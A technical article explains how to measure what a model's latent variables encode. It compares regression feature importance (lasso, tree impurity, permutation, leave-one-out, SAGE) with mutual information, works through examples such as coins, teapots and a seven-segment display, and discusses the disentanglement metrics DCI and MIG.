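# Measuring what latent variables encode: regression feature importance and mutual information

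## Latents, factors and what "encoding" can mean

A trained model turns each input into a list of numbers before it produces an output. This list is the model's representation of the input, and each number in it is a latent (also called a code dimension, unit or neuron). Suppose the inputs are pictures of a single object, rendered with a position, size and colour chosen at random for each picture. These known properties are the factors. Each picture then has latents $z_1, \dots, z_m$, which the model computed, and factors $v_1, \dots, v_d$, which were used to render it. From $n$ such pictures, one can estimate how strongly each latent is related to each factor.

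In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) rendered 200,000 images of a teapot, drawing its azimuth, elevation and red, green and blue colour levels independently from uniform distributions. They then trained four models with ten latents each. A single score for a whole representation would show how well the ten latents together reveal the teapot's azimuth, but not which latents to look at for it, or which to change to rotate the teapot without changing its colour.

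*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons researchers have wanted latents that line up with factors. Such latents could help them discard a nuisance factor, work out how an image would have looked had one factor been different, or learn a new task from fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and found no evidence that such latents reduce the number of examples needed. Researchers still look for latents of this kind in language models, using sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's internal activity as a much longer list of mostly zero numbers, and researchers hope each entry will match one recognisable concept. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the latents in sparse autoencoders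 far outnumber the factors and often the samples too.

### Entropy and information

The entropy of a factor measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is before anyone has looked at a latent:

$$H(v) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Write $H(v \mid z)$ for the uncertainty about $v$ that remains, on average, once $z$ is known. Mutual information (MI) is the reduction:

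$$I(z;v) = H(v) - H(v \mid z) = \sum_{z,v} p(z,v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,v)}{p(z)\,p(v)}.$$

It is symmetric and never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent. For continuous variables integrals replace the sums. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

$$I(z_1;v \mid z_2) = H(v \mid z_2) - H(v \mid z_1, z_2).$$

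The two quantities add up to the information in both latents together, $I(z_1,z_2;v) = I(z_2;v) + I(z_1;v \mid z_2)$.

Take two fair coins, tossed independently, as the latents, and let the factor be the number of heads. The factor is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Once the first coin is known, two equally likely totals remain, which is one bit of uncertainty, so the first coin alone gives half a bit. Someone who has already seen the second coin also faces one bit of uncertainty, and the first coin removes all of it. The conditional information is therefore a full bit, twice the unconditional figure. Other ways of building the factor move the two numbers apart in either direction:

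| Latents and factor | $I(z_1;v)$ | $I(z_1;v \mid z_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ is the first coin; the second is unrelated | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ is the first coin; $z_2$ is a copy of it | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ records whether the two coins differ | 0 | 1 |
| $v$ is the number of heads | 0.5 | 1 |

The copied coin is an example of redundancy, and the factor that records a difference is an example of synergy, meaning that two latents together give information that neither gives alone.

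### Alone, or in addition to the others

A probe is a model trained to predict a factor from the latents. Eastwood and Williams fitted one probe per factor, gave each probe all ten latents as input, and read off a non-negative number for every latent, its feature importance for that factor. These numbers form the latent-factor matrix $R$, which has one row per latent and one column per factor, so $R_{ij}$ scores latent $i$ on factor $j$. One can also fill the matrix with mutual information by setting $R_{ij} = I(z_i;v_j)$. The entries of the two matrices measure different things, which is easy to overlook because the matrices have the same shape and the same summary scores can be computed from either.

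Pairwise mutual information is a marginal measure, meaning that it scores each latent as if the model had no others. A conditional measure scores what a latent adds to the rest. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or whether predicting the disease well requires measuring a particular biomarker. A biomarker that nearly duplicates another can be associated with the disease but add little to the prediction. A variable can also be uninformative alone but informative alongside the others, as with the coins whose difference makes the factor. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no importance score can give insight into both kinds of association at once. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing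 feature importance, treats this as a central distinction among methods and adds that conditional association is substantially harder to estimate.

The word "encode" can refer to either marginal or conditional dependence. Neuroscientists encounter both because they fit models in two directions. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the stimulus, and a decoding model predicts the stimulus from brain activity. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) showed that a feature relevant in an encoding model depends on the stimulus marginally, whereas one relevant in a decoding model depends on it given all the other features. The paper's simplest counterexample also applies to pictures. Let $v$ be an object's position, and let $z_1 = v + e$, where $e$ is an error caused by the lighting. Let $z_2 = e$ be a second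 latent that tracks only the lighting. Position and lighting vary independently, so $I(z_2;v) = 0$. But $v = z_1 - z_2$ exactly, so a linear probe for position will give $z_2$ a weight as large in magnitude as that of $z_1$ (before any rescaling). The probe needs $z_2$ to remove the lighting error from $z_1$, even though position has no effect on $z_2$.

Which of these should count as encoding depends on what one wants to know. When the experimenter sets the factor at random, as with the teapot, Weichwald and colleagues' rules allow a causal reading of the marginal measure. If a latent depends on the factor, then the factor affects it, assuming that no effects cancel out exactly. A conditional measure does not show whether the factor affects a latent. It can pick out the lighting latent, which the factor does not affect, and it can miss a latent that the factor does affect if another latent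 makes it redundant. But the conditional measure is the relevant one for finding the smallest set of latents from which to predict position.

Regression importance is mostly conditional, because the probe is fitted to all the latents together. The clearest case is refitting the probe without one latent and recording how much the error rises. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) proves that, under squared error, this score is zero when the latent doesn't change the mean of the target given the other latents. That is a weaker condition than zero conditional mutual information. A latent that affects only a factor's spread around its mean would score zero but still carry information about the factor. Other importance measures are less purely conditional. Shuffling a latent's values, for instance, also breaks its dependence on the other latents, and some measures fit a separate regression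 to each latent, which makes them marginal.

There are conditions under which the distinction stops mattering. For two latents, the rules for mutual information give

$$I(z_1;v \mid z_2) - I(z_1;v) = I(z_1;z_2 \mid v) - I(z_1;z_2).$$

So the two measures agree if the latents are independent of each other, both overall and once the factor is known. With more than two latents, $z_1$ must be independent of all the others jointly in both cases. Ewald and colleagues require the same two conditions before a zero importance from shuffling implies that the feature on its own is unrelated to the target, and they also require an optimal model and a suitable loss. A colour factor made of hue and brightness would satisfy both conditions if hue and brightness vary independently and each is encoded in its own latent.

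People often state the requirement more loosely, as independent latents and no interactions. That is enough when measuring variance explained. The number of heads has a variance of ½, and each coin accounts for ¼ whether it is considered first or second. But it is not enough when measuring information in bits. As shown above, a coin provides half a bit when considered first and a full bit when considered second, because the two coins, though independent, determine each other once the total is known to be one. Even when marginal and conditional information are equal, synergy and redundancy may both be present. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) shows that conditional minus marginal information equals synergy minus redundancy, and gives an example with half a bit of each, where the difference is zero.

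### Three properties of a representation

Eastwood and Williams describe three properties one might want latents to have. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent relates to at most one factor, judged along the rows of the latent-factor matrix. Completeness is the degree to which a single latent carries each factor, judged along the columns. Informativeness is how well the latents together predict the factors, and it is measured by the probe's error because the matrix doesn't show it. DCI, named after the initials, scores all three properties. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two latents most informative about each factor.

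In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) independently arrived at almost the same list, which they called modularity, compactness and explicitness. The first two terms are interchangeable with Eastwood and Williams's, but explicitness is not quite equivalent to its counterpart. Ridgeway and Mozer want a simple mapping, such as a linear one, from latents to factor, while Eastwood and Williams allow any probe and accept that the result depends on its capacity. On the same latents from one of Eastwood and Williams's teapot models, the normalised error was 0.37 with a linear probe and 0.09 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

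Ridgeway and Mozer also doubted that completeness is desirable. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360° back to 0°, so two nearly identical orientations can get very different values. Storing the angle's sine and cosine instead avoids the jump but takes two latents. Eastwood and Williams had already found several latents that resembled sine and cosine functions of the teapot's azimuth. A low completeness score may therefore reflect a sensible encoding, and it seems better to treat completeness as a description than as a goal.

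The idea of checking a table for one large entry per row and column is older than these papers. It comes from independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate signals, such as the voices in a room, from recordings that mix them. If a matrix $A$ mixes the sources and the algorithm learns an unmixing matrix $W$, then $P = WA$ should be a permutation matrix, apart from scale: every output is one source, in some order. Amari, Cichocki and Yang (1995), in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, learned the unmixing by minimising the mutual information among the outputs, and Yang and Amari (1997), in *Adaptive On-Line Learning Algorithms for Blind Separation*, measured the remaining error as

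$$E = \sum_i \Big( \sum_j \frac{|p_{ij}|}{\max_k |p_{ik}|} - 1 \Big) + \sum_j \Big( \sum_i \frac{|p_{ij}|}{\max_k |p_{kj}|} - 1 \Big).$$

The first sum penalises rows with more than one large entry and the second does the same for columns, so they correspond to disentanglement and completeness respectively. In that linear setting $P$ can be inspected directly, but a neural network has no such matrix, so one has to estimate a substitute using feature importance or mutual information. The need became pressing with the variational autoencoders of 2017 and 2018, which compress an image into a few latents and rebuild it from them. Their designers added penalties meant to push the latents towards independence, and several also proposed a new measure along with their model. By the end of 2018 Locatello and colleagues had six such methods and six measures to compare.

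### Testing a measure where the answer is known

When two measures disagree about a trained model, it is hard to say which is wrong, because nobody knows what the latents really contain. The remedy is to do without the model. The experimenter draws the factors, writes the map from factors to latents by hand, and gives the measure both lists. The correct verdict then follows from the map:

| Map from independent factors to latents | Disentangled | Complete | Informative |
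|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent is one factor, rescaled | yes | yes | yes |
| Each factor appears in two latents | yes | no | yes |
| Each latent is a different weighted sum of all factors, and the sums can be undone | no | no | yes |

The two main studies of this kind are *Measuring Disentanglement*, by Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022, first released in 2020), and one by Joshi and colleagues. Carbonneau and colleagues mostly start with a perfect representation and gradually degrade it. In one experiment they draw 20,000 samples of eight independent factors $v$ and set $z = (1-\alpha)v + \alpha\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 changes $z$ from an exact copy of the factors to pure noise. In another, each latent is a mixture of one factor, with weight $1-\alpha$, and a neighbouring factor, with weight $\alpha$. The factors stay fully recoverable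 while disentanglement and completeness decline, so a good measure of either property should decline with it.

Joshi and colleagues vary the factors as well as the map. Their running example is an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and current and resistance together fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A representation that keeps just temperature and current loses no information, but a measure that counts factors will treat half of them as missing. They combine such sets of factors with nine types of map, usually with 1,000 samples and five factors. One of the nine is the null encoder, whose latents are random numbers unrelated to the input. These latents are technically disentangled, since the definition allows each latent to concern at most one factor and these concern none. Joshi and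 colleagues still require every measure to score them near zero, which is surely right if the score is to be used as evidence that a model has learned something.

These experiments involve no training, so a wrong score comes from the measure. However, the maps are tidier than anything a network is likely to learn. Joshi and colleagues leave out discrete factors and maps with randomness, and they leave a systematic study of learned representations to future work.

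## Feature importance from a fitted regression

We can fill the latent-factor matrix $R$ by regression. We first run the trained model on inputs whose factors are known, and rescale every latent and every factor to mean zero and variance one. We then fit a separate regressor for each factor, using all $m$ latents as input. Most regressors have a setting that controls their complexity, which we choose by the error on held-out data. Column $j$ of $R$ contains the importances from the fitted regressor for factor $j$. Eastwood and Williams split their teapot images into 160,000 for fitting, 20,000 for choosing the settings and 20,000 for the final error. They then removed some combinations of factors for a separate test, which left 142,927, 17,854 and 17,854 images.

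This procedure does not define importance. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023), a later extension of the framework, requires only that each entry capture some notion of a latent's contribution, that no entry be negative and that each column sum to one. Many quantities meet these conditions, and they can rank the same latents differently. Because each column sums to one, a factor that the latents barely predict gets the same total importance as one they predict perfectly, and a regressor fitted to pure noise still produces importances.

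### Lasso weights

The simplest regressor predicts a factor by a weighted sum of the latents. The lasso chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on their size:

$$\min_{W_{1j},\dots,W_{mj}}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big(v_j^{(s)}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}W_{ij}\,z_i^{(s)}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{m}|W_{ij}|.$$

The penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, so the regressor uses few latents. Eastwood and Williams picked the $\alpha$ with the lowest validation error and set $R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|$.

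If the latents are uncorrelated, the weight $W_{ij}$ is the correlation between latent and factor, moved towards zero by $\alpha$, and is zero if the correlation is smaller than $\alpha$ in magnitude. In that case the lasso importance is a marginal measure. If the latents are correlated, each weight depends on all of them, and the lasso tends to keep one of two near-duplicates and drop the other.

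Unless the latents are standardised, the regression weights depend on their units. Doubling a latent halves the weight it needs, which lowers its measured importance and reduces the penalty on that weight. The factors need rescaling too, because disentanglement compares the entries for different factors within a row. The teapot's azimuth runs from 0 to $2\pi$ and its colour levels from 0 to 1, so in raw units a latent equally correlated with azimuth and redness would get a weight about six times larger for azimuth.

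Standardising does not help with curved relationships. Suppose a model stores the azimuth perfectly, as $z_1=\sin v$ and $z_2=\cos v$. The azimuth has a correlation of −0.78 with the sine and zero with the cosine, so a linear probe gives the cosine no importance. Yet the cosine is needed to distinguish 30° from 150°, which have the same sine. Measuring the azimuth from a starting point a quarter-turn away would give the cosine all the weight and the sine none. The best linear prediction explains $6/\pi^2$ of the variance, about 61%, which leaves a normalised error of 0.63 even though the representation has lost no information.

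The errors Eastwood and Williams measured in predicting azimuth are consistent with this. With the lasso, they were 0.61 for a variational autoencoder and 0.80 for a variant, the β-VAE. With a random forest, they were 0.14 and 0.18. The latent variables contained most of the information about azimuth, but a weighted sum of them could not extract it.

### Three tree importances under one name

A decision tree sorts samples through a series of tests such as "is $z_3$ below 0.7?" and predicts the average factor value, or the commonest class, among the samples that end up together. At each node $t$ the algorithm tries many tests and keeps the one that most reduces the impurity $i(t)$, a measure of how mixed the factor's values are. For a continuous factor the impurity is usually the variance. For a discrete one it may be the entropy or the Gini index, which is the chance that two samples drawn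 at random from the node belong to different classes. A test that sends fractions $p_L$ and $p_R$ of the node's samples to the left and right reduces the impurity by

$$\Delta i(t)=i(t)-p_L\,i(t_L)-p_R\,i(t_R).$$

A random forest fits each tree to a random resample of the data, chooses each split from a random subset of the latents, and averages the trees' predictions. Rescaling a latent doesn't change the trees, because the splits depend only on the order of its values.

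Eastwood and Williams describe their forest importance as a split count, meaning the share of splits that use a given latent. The more common choice is impurity importance, which weights each split by what it achieved. Writing $p(t)$ for the fraction of all samples that reach node $t$ and $N_T$ for the number of trees,

$$R_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{T}\ \sum_{t\in T\text{ that split on }z_i}p(t)\,\Delta i(t).$$

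The name "Gini importance" strictly belongs to the version that uses the Gini index, but people often use it for all versions. Gradient boosting gives another importance. It builds trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and typically adds up the impurity decreases over all the trees. Locatello and colleagues used boosted trees to compute DCI. Eastwood and colleagues (2023) refer to the importances of random forests as Gini importances, although the 2018 paper had described split counts. Papers that report "DCI" can therefore fill the matrix with different quantities.

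The choice can reverse a ranking. Let two fair coins, each 0 or 1, determine an object's position as $v=10z_1+z_2$, so that $z_1$ gives the coarse position and $z_2$ a fine adjustment. The variance of $v$ is 25.25, of which the coarse latent accounts for 25. A tree splits first on the coarse latent and then, in each of its two branches, on the fine one. The shares of importance are:

| Importance | Coarse latent | Fine latent |
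|---|---|---|
| Size of the standardised linear weight | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Number of splits | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Decrease in variance | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Decrease in entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Counting splits gives the highest importance to the latent that matters least for the error, because there are more splits later in the tree. Entropy treats the four positions as unordered classes, and each coin supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the class. Linear weights and decreases in variance rank the latents in the same order but give them different shares of the importance, because the weight grows with a latent's effect and the decrease in variance grows with the square of that effect. The variance-based column therefore looks more complete than the weight-based one, though the latents and the predictions are identical.

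Impurity importance also has a well-known bias toward continuous predictors and those with many categories. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 samples of a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors unrelated to it. One predictor was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. Over 1,000 repetitions, the forest gave more importance to the continuous predictor and to those with more categories. Split counts showed this bias too, but it was strongest in impurity importance.

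The bias comes from the search for the best split. A predictor with two categories allows one way of dividing the samples, one with four allows seven, and the number grows exponentially with the number of categories. The more divisions there are to try, the more likely one is to look good by chance. This bias can hide real effects. When Strobl and colleagues made the two-category predictor informative, so that the outcome was positive 30% of the time in one category and 70% in the other, impurity importance still failed to single it out. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) proposed a corrected version that takes little longer to compute than the original.

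This bias matters little for ten continuous latents whose values are all distinct, since each has the same number of possible thresholds. It matters more when the latents are a mix of continuous and discrete, or include those of a sparse autoencoder. A latent that is zero on 99% of inputs has few distinct values, so impurity importance will tend to understate it relative to one that is active on every input.

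### The teapot experiment of 2018

Eastwood and Williams compared four ways of producing ten latents for a teapot with five factors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the images vary most. The β-VAE differs from the ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) in putting more weight, here six times as much, on keeping the latents close to a simple independent distribution. InfoGAN trains an image generator so that another network can recover the latents from the generated pictures. Disentanglement and completeness run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, while a low error is good:

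| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Every model looks more disentangled with the forest than with the lasso. The latents are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the measurement. Some of it probably arises because a linear probe can only approximate curved relationships by combining extra latents that a forest does not need. Some may arise because the two importances are measured in different units, as in the coarse and fine example.

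InfoGAN's lead over the β-VAE also shrinks, from 0.09 with the lasso to 0.01 with the forest. Eastwood and Williams attribute its lead under the lasso to information that is easier to extract, because InfoGAN's latents for elevation and colour were nearly linear in the factors. That is a good reason to prefer InfoGAN if the latents will be used in a linear model, but the lasso scores alone do not show that its latents were less mixed.

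The separate test used 21,238 images of red teapots seen from above, a combination that Eastwood and Williams had removed from the training images. The forest's error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 for the VAE and from 0.10 to 0.16 for the β-VAE. InfoGAN, which had the highest disentanglement of the three neural networks, had the largest increase, from 0.13 to 0.31.

The published tables give one score per model with no spread across training runs, and later work suggests that the spread can be large. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained one type of image autoencoder ten times, changing only the random seed, and its DCI disentanglement averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The models and images differ from those of 2018, but a lead of 0.01, or even 0.09, from single runs is weak evidence that one method is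 better. DCI is still in regular use, including outside image modelling. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, report DCI scores for latents aligned with correlated measurements of the kind found in medicine.

### Importance by removal

Weights exist only for linear models, and split counts and impurity decreases only for trees. For any other probe, such as a neural network, one can make a latent unavailable and record how much the loss $L$ rises. Permutation importance keeps the fitted probe $f_j$ and shuffles the values of latent $i$ across samples, giving shuffled inputs $z^{\pi_i}$. Leave-one-out importance fits a new probe $f_j^{-i}$ to the other latents $z_{-i}$:

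$$R^{\text{perm}}_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(v_j,f_j(z^{\pi_i}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(v_j,f_j(z))\big],$$

$$R^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(v_j,f_j^{-i}(z_{-i}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(v_j,f_j(z))\big].$$

Shuffling is much cheaper. For ten latents and five factors, leaving one out requires 50 extra fits.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves results for linear models that relate permutation importance to leave-one-out importance. For a least-squares probe with squared error and standardised latents, permutation importance is $2W_{ij}^2$ per sample, so the magnitude of the linear weight is permutation importance on another scale. Leave-one-out importance is approximately $W_{ij}^2(1-\rho_i^2)$, where $\rho_i^2$ is the share of latent $i$'s variance that a linear regression on the other latents can explain. It decreases as $\rho_i^2$ rises because the refitted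 probe can use the other latents in place of latent $i$.

In the earlier example, the latent $z_1=v+e$ mixes position $v$ with a lighting error $e$, and the latent $z_2=e$ tracks the lighting alone. The probe predicts position perfectly as $z_1-z_2$. If $v$ and $e$ each have variance 1, shuffling $z_1$ raises the probe's squared error from 0 to 4, while refitting without $z_1$ raises it only to 1, the error of always guessing the average position. Shuffling raises the error more because the probe then subtracts the lighting of one picture from the latent of another.

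Hooker and Mentch object mainly to shuffling inputs with flexible probes, for which such mismatched inputs cause more trouble. If two inputs are strongly related, shuffling one creates combinations that never occur in the data, and the probe's output there depends on how it extrapolates. In their example, testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes sex requires predictions for pregnant men. Uncorrelated latents can have the same problem. The sine and cosine of an angle have zero correlation, but each pair of values lies on a circle, and shuffling one of the two moves most samples off it.

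Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs, five of which had a weight of 1. Two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. With 2,000 samples, random forests and small neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs of equal weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. A linear regression kept the correct order because it extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear. In a second simulation, only one of two correlated inputs affected the outcome. The forest's predictions varied with both inputs outside the region covered by the data, so the irrelevant input was also assigned importance.

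Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already reported that permutation importance favours correlated predictors, and proposed shuffling a predictor only among samples with similar values of the other predictors. Hooker and Mentch found that this kind of conditional shuffling, refitting without the input, and refitting after shuffling it all gave similar rankings. All three methods lower the importance of correlated inputs, and they take more computation because they require either refitting the probe or modelling each input's distribution given the rest. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also reject unrestricted shuffling and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

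Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found ordinary permutation importance unbiased when no predictor was related to the outcome. In other cases, they argue, whether the higher scores of correlated inputs count as a bias depends on the application. In genetics, for example, correlated markers may help to locate the variant that matters. The same argument would apply to listing all latents related to a factor. It is less convincing for DCI, which depends on the relative sizes of the importances, because part of the size may come from inputs that the model never produces.

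Leaving one latent out has the opposite weakness: when others can replace it, the score is close to zero however informative the latent is. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, therefore propose SAGE, which considers every possible set of remaining inputs. Let $g_j(S)$ be the reduction in loss, compared with a constant prediction, when the probe has access only to the latents in a set $S$. The SAGE importance is

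$$R^{\text{SAGE}}_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,m\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[g_j(S\cup\{i\})-g_j(S)\big].$$

Suppose the latents are revealed to the probe one at a time. The formula gives the drop in loss when latent $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The importances sum to $g_j$ for the full set of latents.

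Covert and colleagues tested how well each method's importances predict how useful a group of inputs is. They drew thousands of random subsets, trained a new model on each, and correlated the model's performance with the summed importance of its inputs. On bank-marketing data with 16 inputs, SAGE, permutation and leave-one-out all had correlations above 0.97. On handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs, leave-one-out fell to −0.45, because no single pixel is needed when its neighbours remain. SAGE reached 0.49, but so did permutation and a marginal measure that scored each pixel alone. SAGE was the most consistent overall, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to do much better than simpler measures when there are very many latents.

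SAGE made it possible to compute DCI for neural-network probes, as Eastwood and colleagues (2023) do. When a latent is withheld from the probe, SAGE should average the probe's predictions over values of that latent that are plausible given the known latents. That distribution is hard to estimate, so the standard algorithm draws the missing values independently of the known ones. Like shuffling, this produces combinations of values that never occur in the data, and two perfectly correlated latents may no longer get equal importance. Eastwood and colleagues also note that an importance based on average performance can be zero for a latent the probe uses, if the latent helps on some samples and hurts on others. Estimates can also be negative, and these must be clipped before they go into the matrix.

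### When importance equals information

Suppose that the loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gave to the correct class, and that the probe always outputs the true probabilities. Covert and colleagues show that the reduction in loss $g_j(S)$ is then exactly the mutual information between the factor and the latents in $S$. Adding latent $i$ to $S$ reduces the loss further by the conditional mutual information $I(z_i;v_j\mid z_S)$, and the SAGE importance is a weighted average of such terms.

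Some years earlier, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, had found the same expression for impurity importance. Their theorem states that

$$R_{ij}=\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{\binom{m}{k}(m-k)}\sum_{|B|=k}I(z_i;v_j\mid B),$$

where $B$ runs over all sets of $k$ other latents. It holds under these conditions:

- The latents and the factor are all categorical, and the impurity is entropy.
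- Each node picks its latent at random from those not yet used on the path above it, without regard to how useful the latent is.
- Each node has one branch for every value of its latent, and every path continues until it has used all the latents.
- Both the number of trees and the number of samples are infinite.

In outline, the proof starts with a node that splits on $z_i$ after the latents in $B$ have been used above it. The decrease in entropy at that node is the information that $z_i$ adds about the factor for one combination of values of $B$. Weighting this decrease by the fraction of samples that reach each such node and summing over all combinations gives $I(z_i;v_j\mid B)$. Because the latents appear along a path in random order, the chance that exactly those in $B$ come before $z_i$ is $k!\,(m-k-1)!/m!$, which is both the coefficient in the theorem and the SAGE weight. Sutera, Louppe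 and colleagues (2021) made the connection explicit in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, where they proved that these importances are Shapley values of mutual information.

By a companion theorem, the importances for a factor add up to $I(z_1,\dots,z_m;v_j)$, the information that all the latents together carry about the factor. Louppe's thesis, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), explains why. The entropy of each node between the root and the leaves is subtracted when its parent splits and added when the node itself splits, so these terms cancel and leave the factor's entropy at the root minus the average entropy at the leaves.

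Importance and mutual information can both be measured in bits, so they differ mainly in what they condition on. Pairwise mutual information scores a latent with nothing else known, whereas the forest's importance averages over every subset $B$ of the other latents that might already be known. Each size of $B$, from none of the other latents to all of them, receives a total weight of $1/m$. With ten latents, the unconditional and fully conditional terms each receive a tenth of the weight.

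Louppe and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the seven segments of a digital display, which together identify a digit from 0 to 9. As the digit fixes whether each segment is lit, a segment's mutual information with the digit is simply its own entropy, which one can work out from the display. Setting this beside their importances shows the effect of conditioning:

| Segment | Information alone (bits) | Importance, random splits | Importance, best splits |
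|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Upper left | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Upper right | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Lower left | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Lower right | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Bottom | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

On its own, the bottom segment gives more information than the upper right one, but its importance is lower because other segments supply most of the same information. The importances with random splits sum to 3.32 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely digits. The pairwise figures sum to 5.62 bits because they count shared information more than once.

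Averaging over contexts also makes it impossible to tell from the matrix whether a latent duplicates another or is useless without it. In the coin examples, both kinds of latent receive an importance of half a bit, because the duplicate adds information when it comes first and the complementary latent does so when it comes second.

The last column of the table comes from trees that consider all seven segments at each node and split on the best one, as boosted trees usually do. These trees split on strong segments first, so the others get credit only for the information they add after those splits. The total is still 3.32 bits, but the individual importances are no longer Shapley values. Sutera and colleagues show that two latents that add the same information in every context can receive different importances, and that a latent related to the factor can receive zero. Ordinary random forests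 lie in between, since they choose the best split from a random subset of the segments.

The forests in a typical DCI computation violate several other conditions of the theorem. Trees split continuous latents at thresholds, so one path may test the same latent many times. Louppe and colleagues leave this case and finite samples to future work. For continuous factors, variance usually replaces entropy. The theorem still holds if each information term is replaced by the corresponding reduction in variance, but the importances are then no longer in bits. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proves that such importances split the factor's variance cleanly among independent inputs that do not interact, and argues that otherwise no well-defined split exists.

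Importance also depends on the depth of the trees. Louppe and colleagues prove that with totally randomised trees of depth $q$, it includes only the first $q$ terms of the sum, which condition on fewer than $q$ other latents. At depth one, only the unconditional term remains, so a latent's importance is its mutual information with the factor, divided by $m$. Eastwood and Williams chose the depth by validation error, so if the depth differs between factors, the columns of one matrix may condition on different numbers of latents.

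## Mutual information between one latent and one factor

In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) filled the latent-factor matrix with the mutual information between each latent and each factor to compute MIG. They wanted to avoid classifiers, because classifier-based scores tend to be ad hoc and sensitive to the classifier's settings.

Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it responds to a relation of any shape. Suppose the teapot's azimuth takes one of twelve equally likely values, 15°, 45° and so on up to 345°, and a model stores its sine and cosine as two latents. A linear probe would again give no weight to the cosine. But either latent alone narrows the twelve angles down to two, so each has 2.58 bits of mutual information with the azimuth, out of a possible 3.58.

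Mutual information also stays the same when an invertible function, such as cubing, transforms the latent. By the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from $z$ alone can carry more information about $v$ than $z$ does. Cubing a latent therefore can't add information about the factor, and it can't remove any either, because the cube root recovers the latent. This means the latent doesn't need to be standardised, as it does for regression weights. For a discrete factor, mutual information lies between 0 and $H(v)$, and Chen and colleagues divide by $H(v)$ to make factors with different numbers of values comparable.

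These properties hold for the true mutual information, which depends on the full joint distribution of the latent and the factor. In practice we estimate it from $n$ samples, and the estimate may not have these properties.

### Counting in bins

The commonest estimator cuts the range of the latent into $B_z$ intervals, and that of the factor into $B_v$ unless the factor is already discrete. It then counts how many samples fall into each combination of bins and puts the observed proportions $\hat p$ into the definition:

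$$\hat I(z;v)=\sum_{a=1}^{B_z}\sum_{b=1}^{B_v}\hat p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{\hat p(a,b)}{\hat p(a)\,\hat p(b)}.$$

This is the plug-in estimate. According to Carbonneau and colleagues, most public code for measures based on mutual information uses it, including the widely used library that Locatello and colleagues released.

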